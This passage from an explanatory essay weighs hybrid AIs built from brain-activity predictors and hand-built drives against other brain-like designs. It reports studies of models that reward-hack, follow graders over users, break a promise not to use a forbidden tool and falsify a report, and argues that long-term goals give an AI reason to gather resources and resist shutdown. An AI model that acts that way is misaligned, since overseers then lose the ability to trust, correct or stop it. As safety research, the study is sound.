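A copied rule has to be quite accurate, because its errors add up. Suppose that in a real brain, success strengthens a connection by 0.04 and failure weakens it by the same amount. If the person succeeds half the time, the connection ends up as strong as it started. If the copied rule weakens the connection by only 0.03 after each failure, the hybrid's connection will be 0.5 stronger after 100 attempts, and the hybrid may persist where the person would have given up. Checking a single update after a failure would show an error of only 0.01.

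A memo posted on LessWrong in April 2026 argues that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would probably remain coherent but gradually diverge from the original person. It compares this to long-term drug use, which leaves someone recognisably the same but changes their personality, how they learn and how they handle emotions. As evidence, it notes that SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, alter emotional processing, and that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. It adds that changing one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects how people think, and that lack of sleep interferes with the protein production that helps memories last.

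By contrast, people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. According to the memo, this suggests that the rules for moment-to-moment activity are more forgiving than those for learning.

This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effects of learning rules. Benzodiazepines strengthen inhibition between neurons within minutes, and COMT affects how long dopamine remains active, so both change the brain's ongoing activity as well as what it learns. Losing tissue also differs from altering a learning rule everywhere. Still, the examples show that small chemical changes can noticeably affect a person, which is reason to distrust a plasticity rule that is only roughly right.

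Getting the learning rule right would be difficult because learning involves processes that last from a fraction of a second to several weeks. Microscopes that can resolve individual synapses across a brain require dead tissue, so researchers can't use them to follow the same synapses as someone learns. The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring how they change. Its very rough estimate is $100 million for a million measurements and $5 billion to $10 billion for a hundred million. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough, or whether neurons in a dish learn as they do in a brain.

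### From activity to action

The hybrid has to act to earn a reward, so designers need a decoder that turns predicted motor cortex activity into commands such as "reach left", and a controller that turns those commands into joint movements. In people, the brainstem and spinal cord do much of this conversion, so cortical recordings don't capture that part.

The body must also send back signals such as hunger and pain. A simulated body could lose energy over several hours and signal a burn within milliseconds. Designers would have to decide how much heat or pressure counts as harmful, and how much pain it should cause.

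Simulated flies give some idea of how much of this a copied nervous system can supply. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the wiring of one female and one male fly in simulated bodies, including the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Sugar on the mouthparts made both flies extend their feeding tube. When something pushed a leg joint, neurons activated the muscles that resisted the push. This reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different simulated muscles and motors. But neither fly could walk on six legs or stay upright in the air without an engineered controller. Muñoz Arias suggests that the wiring diagrams may lack necessary information, such as the true strengths of connections and most of the direct electrical links between neurons.

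A body can also do only one thing at a time, so a hybrid with several active drives could waste time switching between them. Suppose hunger is at 5.0, thirst is at 4.9, and each mouthful lowers the corresponding drive by 0.2. If food and water are five minutes apart and the hybrid always acts on the stronger drive, it will take one bite, walk to the water, take one sip and walk back. With a bonus of 1 added to whichever drive it is already acting on, it would take six bites before leaving. The mice in Richman and colleagues' experiment were similarly persistent.

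Pain must be able to override this persistence, and a copied brain may not balance the two correctly. Muñoz Arias's male fly usually backed away when something touched one of its antennae while it had no command to walk. With a moderate walking command it nearly stopped, and with a strong one it barely slowed down. A hybrid with the same weakness might reach across a hot stove for food if it were hungry enough.

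### A copied fly brain in a simulated body

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards slices of banana, stopped to clean dust from its antennae, and then ate. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team joined an existing model of about 140,000 brain neurons to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passed sensations to the brain model and commands to the body. This account is much more modest than the chief executive's announcement, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

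| Part of the loop | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections between brain neurons | Copied from electron microscope images of a fly's brain |
| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits others | Inferred from its predicted chemical messenger |
| How each neuron responds to input | A simplified mathematical model |
| Which neurons respond to sugar or dust | Chosen by the makers from published experiments |
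| Which neurons steer, start grooming or start feeding | Chosen by the makers from published experiments |
| How strongly those neurons affect the body | Largely set by hand |
| Leg movements for walking and grooming | Produced by controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Hunger, hormones and learning | Largely missing |

The fly therefore has a loop between brain and body, but hardly any of the drives a hybrid is supposed to have. It feeds when it tastes sugar, whether or not it needs food. The model keeps no record of hunger, so earlier meals should not make the fly feed less.

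Critics mainly objected that the copied brain contributes little to the behaviour in the video. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the body's controllers can already make it walk and groom, so the brain model only has to trigger the right one. A short script that told the fly to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward would produce a very similar video. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord help turn commands into leg movements, and the model has none of them. Eon Systems acknowledges that the visual system shown flickering in the video had little effect on behaviour.

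Others were unhappy with how the company announced the result. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the code Eon released was for the brain model from a 2024 paper, and that the new link to the body was still unpublished. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, one of the company's advisers, said he had warned it not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* called for agreed tests of what counts as a successful emulation.

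*The digital sphinx*, a paper from the University of Washington, illustrates the scientific objection. The researchers attached the wiring diagram of a worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to the body of a fly. They used reinforcement learning to train the networks connecting the two, and the fly walked. Those networks had presumably compensated for the mismatch between brain and body. One reviewer replied that the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm, and another wanted the researchers to try a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's. The experiment shows that convincing movement is poor evidence for a copied brain, but without that comparison it doesn't establish that the worm's wiring contributed nothing.

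Minnick and colleagues did make such a comparison. Their fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses, while flies with shuffled wiring reached 18%. This is weaker evidence that the real wiring did the navigating than it appears, because the turns came from a rule the researchers had written, which compared the odour on the two sides of the head. The brain model supplied a single number, the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. The fly's learned avoidance worked through the same number, which training changed from 1.41 to −0.33.

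Muñoz Arias rebuilt this system and switched the rule off. The fly did no better than a random walk, although its brain was still producing the number. With the rule back on and the number fixed at 1, the intact fly reached an average of 23.5 of the 32 sources, a fly with shuffled wiring reached 22.9, and a fly without a working mushroom body reached 24.8. The copied wiring mattered in the original experiment only because it set that number.

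Designers of a hybrid could run the same checks by shuffling the predictor's weights, or holding constant the few signals that reach the body, and seeing whether the hybrid still finds its glass of water. If it does, the decoder or the controllers are producing the behaviour, and the person's brain recordings contribute little to it.

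## What happens when human-trained AI models are given specified rewards

Researchers haven't trained a hybrid with rewards, so the closest evidence about how much of the recorded person would remain comes from language models, the networks behind chatbots. Developers train these in a similar order. The network first learns to predict text that people wrote and picks up many human habits of speech and reasoning. Developers then choose a reward, such as a point for each correct answer, and use reinforcement learning to make the network earn more of it. In either kind of model, this second stage may undo what the network learned from people in the first.

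### How reward overrides a habit

Developers can penalise the network for moving away from its original habits. The standard objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

*J*(π) = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ lists how likely each behaviour was in the original model, and π lists how likely each one is now. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two lists are. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the behaviours that the new model produces, and it is zero if the lists are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result is

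π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

Training multiplies the original probability of each behaviour *x* by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the behaviour's reward. *Z* rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a thirsty person asks for a drink 99% of the time and snatches someone else's 1% of the time, and that snatching earns 1 more unit of reward because it is quicker. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of snatching by about 2.7, which raises its probability from 1% to about 2.7%. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which raises the probability from the same 1% to more than 99.5%.

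*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the formula. Rearranging it gives *r* = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log *Z*, and putting that into the objective gives

*J*(π) = β log *Z* − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, so the objective is largest when the divergence in the second term is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues interpreted this result by treating the original model as a prior (the probabilities held before seeing new evidence) and the reward as the evidence. With β at 0.1, one unit of reward counts as evidence of 22,000 to 1, which would overwhelm most priors.

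Rarity protects against this less than one might hope, and only a starting probability of exactly zero protects completely. With β at 0.1, a behaviour that starts at 1% needs a reward advantage of 0.46 to reach 50%. A behaviour that starts at one in a million is 10,000 times rarer but needs an advantage of 1.38, only three times as large.

Real training differs from the formula because it can strengthen only behaviours that occur during training. In a run with 12,800 attempts, a behaviour with a 1% chance per attempt would occur about 128 times, but a one-in-a-million behaviour would have only about a 1.3% chance of occurring at all. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simple model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, and argues that a model's alignment before heavy reward training deserves particular attention. A hybrid would have to get that alignment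 from the people whose brain activity was recorded.

The penalty may also help less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that adding it often achieves little more than stopping training early. At the same distance from the original model, the penalised models earned more of the measured reward than models stopped early, but did no better at what the designers wanted.

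### Habits that spread without a reward of their own

Snatching spreads in this example because it earns more reward. A habit can also spread because it tends to accompany something that earns reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with a formula that biologists know as the Price equation:

change in a trait's average level = Cov(ω, *s*)

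For each response, *s* is how strongly it shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies its probability. Cov is their covariance, which is positive when they tend to be high together. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. If one step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9, the covariance is 0.05, so agreement rises from 50% to 55%. The formula gives the same result whether the designers rewarded agreement or agreement happened to accompany correct answers.

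The researchers tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint that another person had suggested one of the four answers. The model earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. The hints were correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the version of the training. Each run used 1,600 questions, with eight attempts at each.

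The researchers then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. The reward always favoured the right answer, so it had no loophole. But a hint that is right half the time is right twice as often as a guess among four options, and following it was evidently easier for such a small model to learn than arithmetic.

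A more capable model might have learned the arithmetic instead, but a hybrid could still pick up habits in the same way. If people usually brought it water after it agreed with them, it might learn to flatter them, even though its drive module rewarded only hydration. As with Metoyer's reset action, reading the rules wouldn't reveal the problem, in this case because the link between agreement and water comes from how people treat the hybrid.

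Researchers are starting to measure these pressures in larger models. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues introduced trait selection decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several kinds of reward training. Such measurements could eventually help designers identify which part of a hybrid's training made it flatter users.

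### Pleasing the grader

Designers should worry most about the habit of working for the reward itself. In language models, rewards usually come from a grader, an automated process that scores answers during training. A model that writes good code because users want it behaves the same as one that does so to earn the reward, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared their styles. They call a model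 reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour follows what it has learned about the grader.

To check the method, three models were first trained to please known targets: one the grader, one users, and one the leadership of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The method usually identified the right target, except that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already did.

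They then applied the method to four stages of one training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. This run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming tests, later stages sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented European law. The results changed much less for conflicts between any two of the others, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to documents about authorities in general.

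In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could finish only by using that tool. This time the documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing tasks | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
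|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also grew in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report. The late model could therefore keep its promises, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the trend. Both sets of documents made the early model break its promise much less often, probably because their discussion of honesty affected it whichever side the grader was on. The increase in reward-seeking was also weaker, and sometimes absent, on two of the four main programming tests.

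Training that directly encourages cheating had a larger effect. Højmark and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to reward-hack, meaning to earn a high reward in ways the designers didn't intend. On one choice of programming style, the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the reward-hacking version shifted by 86. In another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

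Reward training doesn't always increase reward-seeking. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reward training, and found no increase. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that every model would behave like o3. The two models differ in many ways, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

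Training variety might be one factor. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to compare reasoning about reward with habits that earn reward without it. A habit may work in only one kind of task, whereas reasoning about reward is useful in all of them. Reward-seeking could therefore win in the toy model even if it started out very rare, as long as the training was varied enough. The framework from van der Weij and colleagues also predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks.

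If that is right, designers of a hybrid would face a trade-off in how varied to make its world. Its thought assessors need variety so that they don't attach affection to something incidental, such as a white coat, but variety might also make the hybrid more likely to work for its drive module's readings. It might then keep its promises only when doing so earned reward.

### When reward improved behaviour

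Reward training can also spread good habits. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reward training with training that rewarded 15 traits in conversations, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. Each conversation came with written criteria for a good response. A comparison model received only the usual training, with the same amount of computing power.

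The model with the extra conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests, which covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and other subjects. Its average advantage across all the tests was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three.

In another version, all the added conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 tests in other areas. For example, it did less reward hacking in programming tasks. When the researchers later trained the version whose added conversations covered all the subjects to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, its behaviour on other tests deteriorated less than the comparison model's.

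This is encouraging for designers who want to give a hybrid social drives, because a small amount of well-chosen reward had broad effects. However, the experiment rewarded good behaviour directly, so it doesn't show that habits learned from people would survive a reward for something else. The reward criteria were also much more sophisticated than a drive. They could distinguish an honest correction from an evasive one, whereas Yoshida and Man's social drive only registers how well fed a partner appears to be.

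Another approach is to change the instructions instead of the reward. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned reward hacking in training also began to misbehave in other ways. One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that such hacks are acceptable. The model then isn't defying the developers when it uses them, so it may be less likely to learn defiance as a general habit. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still have undesirable effects.

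Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, later followed up Anthropic's experiment using different models. A reader of their results pointed out that misbehaviour was most common, on average, when the instructions asked the model to hack, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding. But misbehaviour was rare on every test except one, and the margins of error were fairly wide, so the disagreement may be due to chance. The study still casts some doubt on Anthropic's finding, so designers of a hybrid should probably not rely on telling it which of its rewards are mistakes.

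### Text is not brain activity

Language models learn from far more varied human behaviour than any cortical predictor does. People have written about asking for drinks, stealing them and going without, so a language model starts with a reasonable estimate of how likely each is. TRIBE v2 was trained on recordings of people who were only watching and listening, so it has no usable estimate of how often they would steal a drink. Without that prior, the reward determines the behaviour. A hybrid might therefore keep less of a person's character than a language model keeps of human habits in general.

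The penalty for diverging from the original model would also be harder to apply. A language model's output is its behaviour, so penalising changes to the output directly limits changes in behaviour. In a hybrid, a decoder turns predicted brain activity into action. A small change in predicted motor activity could make the hybrid snatch something instead of asking for it, yet add less to the penalty than a harmless change across the whole visual cortex. Designers would have to penalise changes in the hybrid's actions as well as in its predicted activity.

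Reward could also change a predictor's internal activity without changing its behaviour. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) compares small recurrent networks that learned a decision task from rewards with others that learned it from correct answers. Both kinds could become highly accurate, but the activity of the networks trained on rewards often settled into near-repeating rhythms, especially when the evidence was ambiguous. In a hybrid, the drive module and the thought assessors connect to particular patterns of activity, so a change like this could stop them working properly while the hybrid still appeared to behave normally.

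### Drives that can be satisfied

Rewards based on bodily needs might be safer than task scores in one respect, because they disappear once the body reaches its set point. With task scores, a language model can earn another point for every question it answers, no matter how many it has already answered. The formula for reward training can be used to estimate roughly how much a disappearing reward would help.

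This example uses the squared drive from the earlier ones, with a set point of 100 for water. The hybrid can get a drink worth 20 water only by snatching. The person it copies snatches 1% of the time, and β is 400.

| Water level | Reward for the drink | Probability of snatching after training |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 1% |
| 80 | 400 | 2.7% |
| 60 | 1,200 | 17% |
| 20 | 2,800 | 92% |

A hybrid with enough water keeps the person's manners, whereas a fixed reward of 1,200 for every drink would keep the probability of snatching at 17% even when the hybrid wasn't thirsty. But squaring the drive also makes the rewards very large when the need is severe. Designers could limit this by capping the reward or never letting the simulated body get close to dehydration. They would also have to choose β to suit the scale of the drives, because with β at 1, even the reward of 400 would make snatching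 practically certain.

These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment, and they assume the hybrid can learn a separate habit for each water level. Real networks use many of the same weights in different situations. Training on health conversations changed how Jagadeesh and colleagues' model wrote code, so a hybrid that learned to snatch when desperate might well keep doing so when it was no longer thirsty.

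A hybrid might also receive rewards much more slowly than a language model. Soubki and colleagues' small model learned to follow wrong hints over 12,800 scored answers. A hybrid that drank ten times a day would take about three and a half years to collect that many rewards for drinking. That would give people time to notice a bad habit forming, but not if designers ran the simulated body at a thousand times normal speed.

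It is harder to guess whether a hybrid would become reward-seeking. Language models learn about graders and AI training from text. Højmark and colleagues found that early and late versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in about 30% of their responses on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Recordings of people watching films would contain little about drive modules. But most adults know that a painkiller can stop pain without healing the injury, and a predictor good enough to plan a trip to the kitchen might similarly work out that it could stop its own thirst without drinking.

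Designers could study some of these differences without building a hybrid. They could train two copies of a language model on the same tasks, giving one a point for every success and the other a simulated need that each success reduces and that slowly returns. They could then use Højmark and colleagues' test to see whether the second copy was less inclined to side with its grader. This would be an inexpensive way to find out whether drives that can be satisfied are any safer, though it wouldn't settle how reward affects a network trained on brain activity.

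## Whether a hybrid would be more trustworthy than a design from scratch

The main alternative to the hybrid is Byrnes's brain-like AGI designed from scratch. That design needs no brain recordings, so the hybrid is worth the extra work mainly if it would be more trustworthy.

It is hard to compare how trustworthy these systems are without a way to measure it. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, scientists haven't even agreed on what would count as a good enough emulation. But designers could put any of these systems through three tests.

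1. Experts study the system's drives, then predict what it will pursue in a series of situations. Some of these should offer an easy way to quiet a drive without meeting the need behind it, as Metoyer's reset action did. If the predictions are mostly right, the system's motives are predictable.
2. The system and a large group of people face the same dilemmas, none of which resembles anything in the training data. If two randomly chosen people agree on 80% of them, a system that agrees with a random person on 79% is making human-like choices, and one that agrees on 50% isn't.
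3. The system learns from experience for several months, and the designers then repeat the first two tests. Its motives are stable if its answers have changed no more than people's do over the same period.

These tests are easier to run on software than on a person, because designers can copy the system and restore it after every trial. If it does something dangerous in one situation out of 1,000, about 3,000 trials give a 95% chance of catching it. Averages can mislead, though, because a system that agreed with people about everything except when to use violence might still score 79%. A spiteful person could also pass all three tests, so designers have to choose whom they want the system to resemble.

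### Four systems compared

Nobody has built any of the four systems in this table, so the entries are judgements based on what researchers know about the parts.

| System | Predictable motives | Human-like choices in new situations | Stable motives under learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with hand-built drives | Good for the drives, worse for learned habits | Fairly good near the recorded situations, poor far from them | Drives stay fixed, but inherited habits may drift towards whatever earns reward |
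| Hybrid with emulated drives | Hard to read, though familiar if the copy is accurate | Better for social choices, if the copy includes social drives | Drives change with experience, as a person's do, and copying errors add up |
| Brain-like AGI designed from scratch | Good for the drives, worse for learned habits | Unknown, since it depends on the rewards and the upbringing | Drives stay fixed, and habits form under the drives that later maintain them |
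| Full emulation | Hard to read, but familiar to anyone who knows the person | Best, by definition | About as stable as the person's, if the learning rules are accurate |

On the first test, a hybrid with hand-built drives has no clear advantage over the design from scratch, because both attach a short, readable reward function to a large network that nobody fully understands. Any advantage would have to come from the second test, and today's predictors offer little basis for one. A trustworthy predictor would need recordings of people making real decisions, including hard ones, rather than just watching films.

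The design from scratch may do better on the third test. A hybrid gets its habits from a person with one set of drives and then maintains them with another set. Suppose the recorded person kept promises partly because breaking them felt shameful, and the drive module doesn't produce shame. Whenever the hybrid gains something by breaking a promise, learning weakens the old habit, and nothing strengthens it again. If each lapse weakens the habit by 5%, about a tenth of its original strength remains after 45 lapses.

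An emulated drive module with working social drives or a full emulation might avoid this problem. But small errors in a copied learning rule could still make either one diverge from the original person.

### What the hybrid starts with

In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes points out that MuZero, an AI system that learns to play games, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. A hybrid whose drive module produced no signal would instead behave roughly like the people whose brains were recorded. Leaving something out of the reward function would therefore do less immediate damage in a hybrid than in a design from scratch, which may never develop behaviour that no reward supports.

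A hybrid's drives could also attach to the human concepts its cortical model has learned. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways that people come to take pride in a quality. Someone might be proud of knowing everything about Disney princesses because older children they admire care about it, or because they love the films so much that the interest becomes part of their self-image. Byrnes thinks the second route explains why some people are so keen to find and share the truth, and suggests that we may want an AGI to be like them. Designers working from scratch would have to recreate the drives and experiences that produce this self-image. A predictor trained on people who are proud of their honesty might already have it, but would still need a drive to sustain it.

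The hybrid's parts are also fairly easy to check. Designers can compare the predictor with brain recordings, the drive module with how much real animals eat and drink, and the connection between them with experiments like those of Allen and colleagues. If the whole system misbehaves, they can swap in a different drive module and see whether the fault disappears. The learner in a design from scratch is harder to check because no recording shows what its internal activity should be.

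A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a similar argument for emulation in general. Ordinary scientists could test whether an emulated mouse matches a real one, but they can't easily tell whether a method for making AI safe is working. This is probably the best argument for the hybrid, even though two parts that pass their own tests can still become unstable once connected.

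### Controlled AGI and social instincts

*Intro to brain like AGI safety 12 two paths forward* describes two possible routes to safe brain-like AGI, which may overlap. The first is a controlled AGI, where designers decide quite specifically what it should want and try to make it want that. The second is an AGI with human-like social instincts, where designers follow Byrnes's plan of installing the innate drives behind human kindness. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks the second route is more likely to succeed, but he thinks a compassionate AGI would also need an architecture that lets people correct it.

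A hybrid with emulated drives would follow the second route, while one with hand-built drives could follow either. However, a hybrid is an awkward starting point for a controlled AGI because its predictor has already learned human habits. Designers might want a system that lets people switch it off, but most of the people whose brains were recorded would object to being switched off, and the predictor may have learned to object too.

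Byrnes doesn't think raising an AGI in a loving human family would be enough to make it safe. On his theory, children learn kindness from affection because their innate drives respond to it, so recording people from loving families wouldn't be enough either.

Both routes therefore depend on choosing the right rewards. Byrnes expects the code of any brain-like AGI to contain a "reward function slot", and thinks nobody yet knows what to put in it to keep the AGI from being callously indifferent to people. A hybrid has the same slot. Designers who write the reward function by hand face the problems of Khan's lonely animals, which could feel better by attacking each other, and of Yoshida and Man's agents, which might settle for a partner who only looked well fed. They could use an emulated module instead, but that would require measurements nobody has, and an accurate copy would include human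 spite.

Long-term goals make a mistake in the slot more dangerous. Byrnes uses "consequentialist preferences" to mean preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or more ahead. A system with such preferences has reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down, because both help with almost any goal. Even thirst could have this effect, since a hybrid that wants to keep its water level right for years to come has a reason to take control of the water supply.

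Heavy discounting would reduce the danger. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its full value, so securing the distant water supply would hardly seem worthwhile, and neither would any other project that took 1,000 steps. Byrnes expects an AGI without long-term preferences to achieve little and lose out to an AGI built by a less careful company.

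Copying people involves a similar trade-off. Byrnes argues that language models follow instructions fairly sensibly because they learned mainly by imitation, and that imitation also stops them from getting far beyond what people already know. That limit has turned out to be looser than Byrnes suggests. Still, the more a hybrid learns to do things that the recorded people couldn't, the less we can predict its behavior from their recordings.

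Byrnes also disagrees with the essay against emulation research about how much designers must understand before they can trust an AGI. A commenter on the essay, evidently Byrnes, compares AGI to future generations. We can't predict what our descendants will decide, but we hope that people with good dispositions will decide well, and we might treat an AGI with a good disposition the same way. The essay's author replies that we know future humans will share our values because they are human, but that with a new kind of mind we would first need to understand reflective stability, meaning whether its values would survive its efforts to rethink and modify itself.

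A hybrid would have more in common with our descendants than a designed learner would, but our descendants will inherit human drives as well as a human cortex. The comparison with future generations therefore supports a hybrid with emulated social drives much better than one with a few hand-built drives.

### Filling gaps with machine learning

The essay's own objection applies to projects that copy as much of a brain as they can measure and train a network to supply the rest. Training favours anything that works, and it is much easier to find something that works than something that works the way a person does. Filling gaps this way can therefore make a system more capable without making it much more human. The essay gives the hypothetical example of a near-copy that behaves just like a human for 30 seconds and then gradually becomes more alien, because engineers trained its learning rules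 to be as effective as human ones rather than the same.

A cortical predictor is entirely a trained network, so by this standard nearly all of it is gap. The essay also argues that humane values probably depend on many separate features of the brain, and that a copy missing even one of them might be unsafe to run. A drive module would supply one large missing feature, but the striatum, the amygdala and the brain's own learning rules would still be missing or approximated.

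The participants in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discussed almost exactly this case, a large network trained to predict neural activity instead of words. One thought it would be slightly better than a language model, because neural activity reveals more about the process that generates behaviour, but still saw a serious risk that it would go wrong in unfamiliar situations. Another worried that such a network might match people's inputs and outputs while working quite differently inside.

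A more hopeful suggestion about full emulations drew on a principle credited to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that the simplest way to fake many of a thing's features is to be that thing. If a model has to match a person's recordings, behaviour and responses to stimulation all at once, fewer inhuman mechanisms will fit. This argument has some force, but Qian and colleagues' false line attractors show that many wrong mechanisms can fit recordings alone. The argument becomes convincing only with far more stimulation data than researchers have for people.

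A better reply is that the hybrid should be compared with a brain-like AGI designed from scratch, not with a full emulation. The design from scratch has no claim to be human, so the weakness of the hybrid's claim doesn't make it the worse of the two. The danger is that people will forget how weak that claim is. Someone who hears that a system "runs on" a kind person's brain recordings may give it access to a bank account or a laboratory that they would never give to an unfamiliar machine.

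### Copying without understanding

Byrnes gives eight examples to support a different objection to plans that copy a brain's components without working out what they are for.

| Example | Why a copy might miss it |
|---|---|
| Oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus fire together every few minutes while a baby suckles | It took decades to build a model that did this, and it relied on chemicals released from dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals |
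| Animals come to dislike a new taste if they feel sick a few hours later | The chemical traces of the taste last for 3 to 8 hours, much longer than many experiments |
| Some connections in the thalamus join three neurons instead of two | One of the three uses its dendrites to send signals |
| Researchers struggled to simulate two particular circuits | They had trouble even though they knew what behaviour to aim for |
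| The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons | Models still don't reproduce all of its behaviour |
| Neurons can store information in the cell nucleus | A wiring diagram doesn't show it |
| Gene activity in glia, the brain's supporting cells, changes over hours | A model containing only neurons leaves it out |
| Many receptors set off long chains of reactions inside the cell | The reactions can do almost anything, over almost any length of time |

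Researchers who know what a circuit does can tell whether their model of it is good enough. Without that knowledge, they can't tell from a mismatch with the data what they left out or whether it matters. Byrnes therefore prefers to work out the function first. It is easy to write a program that releases a pulse of oxytocin every few minutes during suckling, but very hard to get the same pulses from a simulation of individual neurons.

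A hand-built drive module largely avoids this objection because its designers start from the function. An emulated module is the most vulnerable to it, since the hypothalamus is full of the slow chemical signals in these examples. The predictor is somewhere in between. It learns directly from activity, so nobody has to model glia or receptors, but it can learn only about delays that fit within the data it receives. OmniMouse forecasts from one second of past activity, while the taste example depends on changes in the insular cortex that can last eight hours.

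Davidad has worked on emulating *C. elegans* and is still hopeful about emulating people, so not everyone who knows the failures well draws Byrnes's conclusion. One proposal in the davidad discussion is to practise on organoids, small clusters of human brain cells grown in a dish. Researchers would record a living organoid, slice and scan it, and check whether a simulation built from the scan reproduces the recorded activity. This would reveal missing details even if nobody knew what the tissue was for. But an organoid doesn't feel thirst or shame, so it would be a poor test of the details that matter for drives.

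### If the copy were perfect

Even a faithful emulation might not deserve special trust. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the April 2026 memo that warned about slightly wrong learning rules, calls the safety case for emulation weak. The memo's reasons are that people aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI systems, and that nobody knows how a person would cope with waking up as software, perhaps alongside many copies of themselves. A slightly inaccurate copy might be effectively drunk or insane. Drugs and small genetic differences already alter people's personalities, and making an emulated person much cleverer would be a bigger change than either.

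The memo argues that AI systems are preferable partly because developers can see much more of what happens inside them and will have tested them far more. It also argues that emulations probably wouldn't teach us much about human values that we couldn't learn more easily from language models or from people themselves. A commenter on the essay against emulation research adds that very powerful people have rarely treated weaker ones well, which would be a problem if an emulation became much more capable than everyone else.

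The best argument for trusting a hybrid more is that we have long experience of how human minds fail and none with minds designed from scratch. A participant in the davidad discussion observed that human minds usually go wrong in recognisably human ways. Most of us can spot a colleague who has become exhausted, vain or resentful, and we have contracts, courts and elections to limit the damage.

That reply helps the case for a hybrid only if the hybrid fails in human ways. People might recognise resentment in a hybrid, but not a fault that kept it looking for food when it badly needed water. Some of the memo's other criticisms do not apply to a hybrid. Designers can inspect every number in the predictor and read a hand-built drive module, so the hybrid is about as open to inspection as a language model. It should also be much cheaper than a detailed emulation, which by the memo's estimate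 would need about 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour to run in real time.

### Who controls the drives

The ability to change a mind's drives has long been part of the appeal of emulation. Koene (2011) argued that full access to a mind's operations would let people experiment with gradual changes to its abilities and reward functions while keeping its behaviour directed towards survival. Such changes would be fairly easy to make in a hybrid. If the hybrid became too anxious or too attached to one technician, its owner could adjust the rule responsible and run the tests again.

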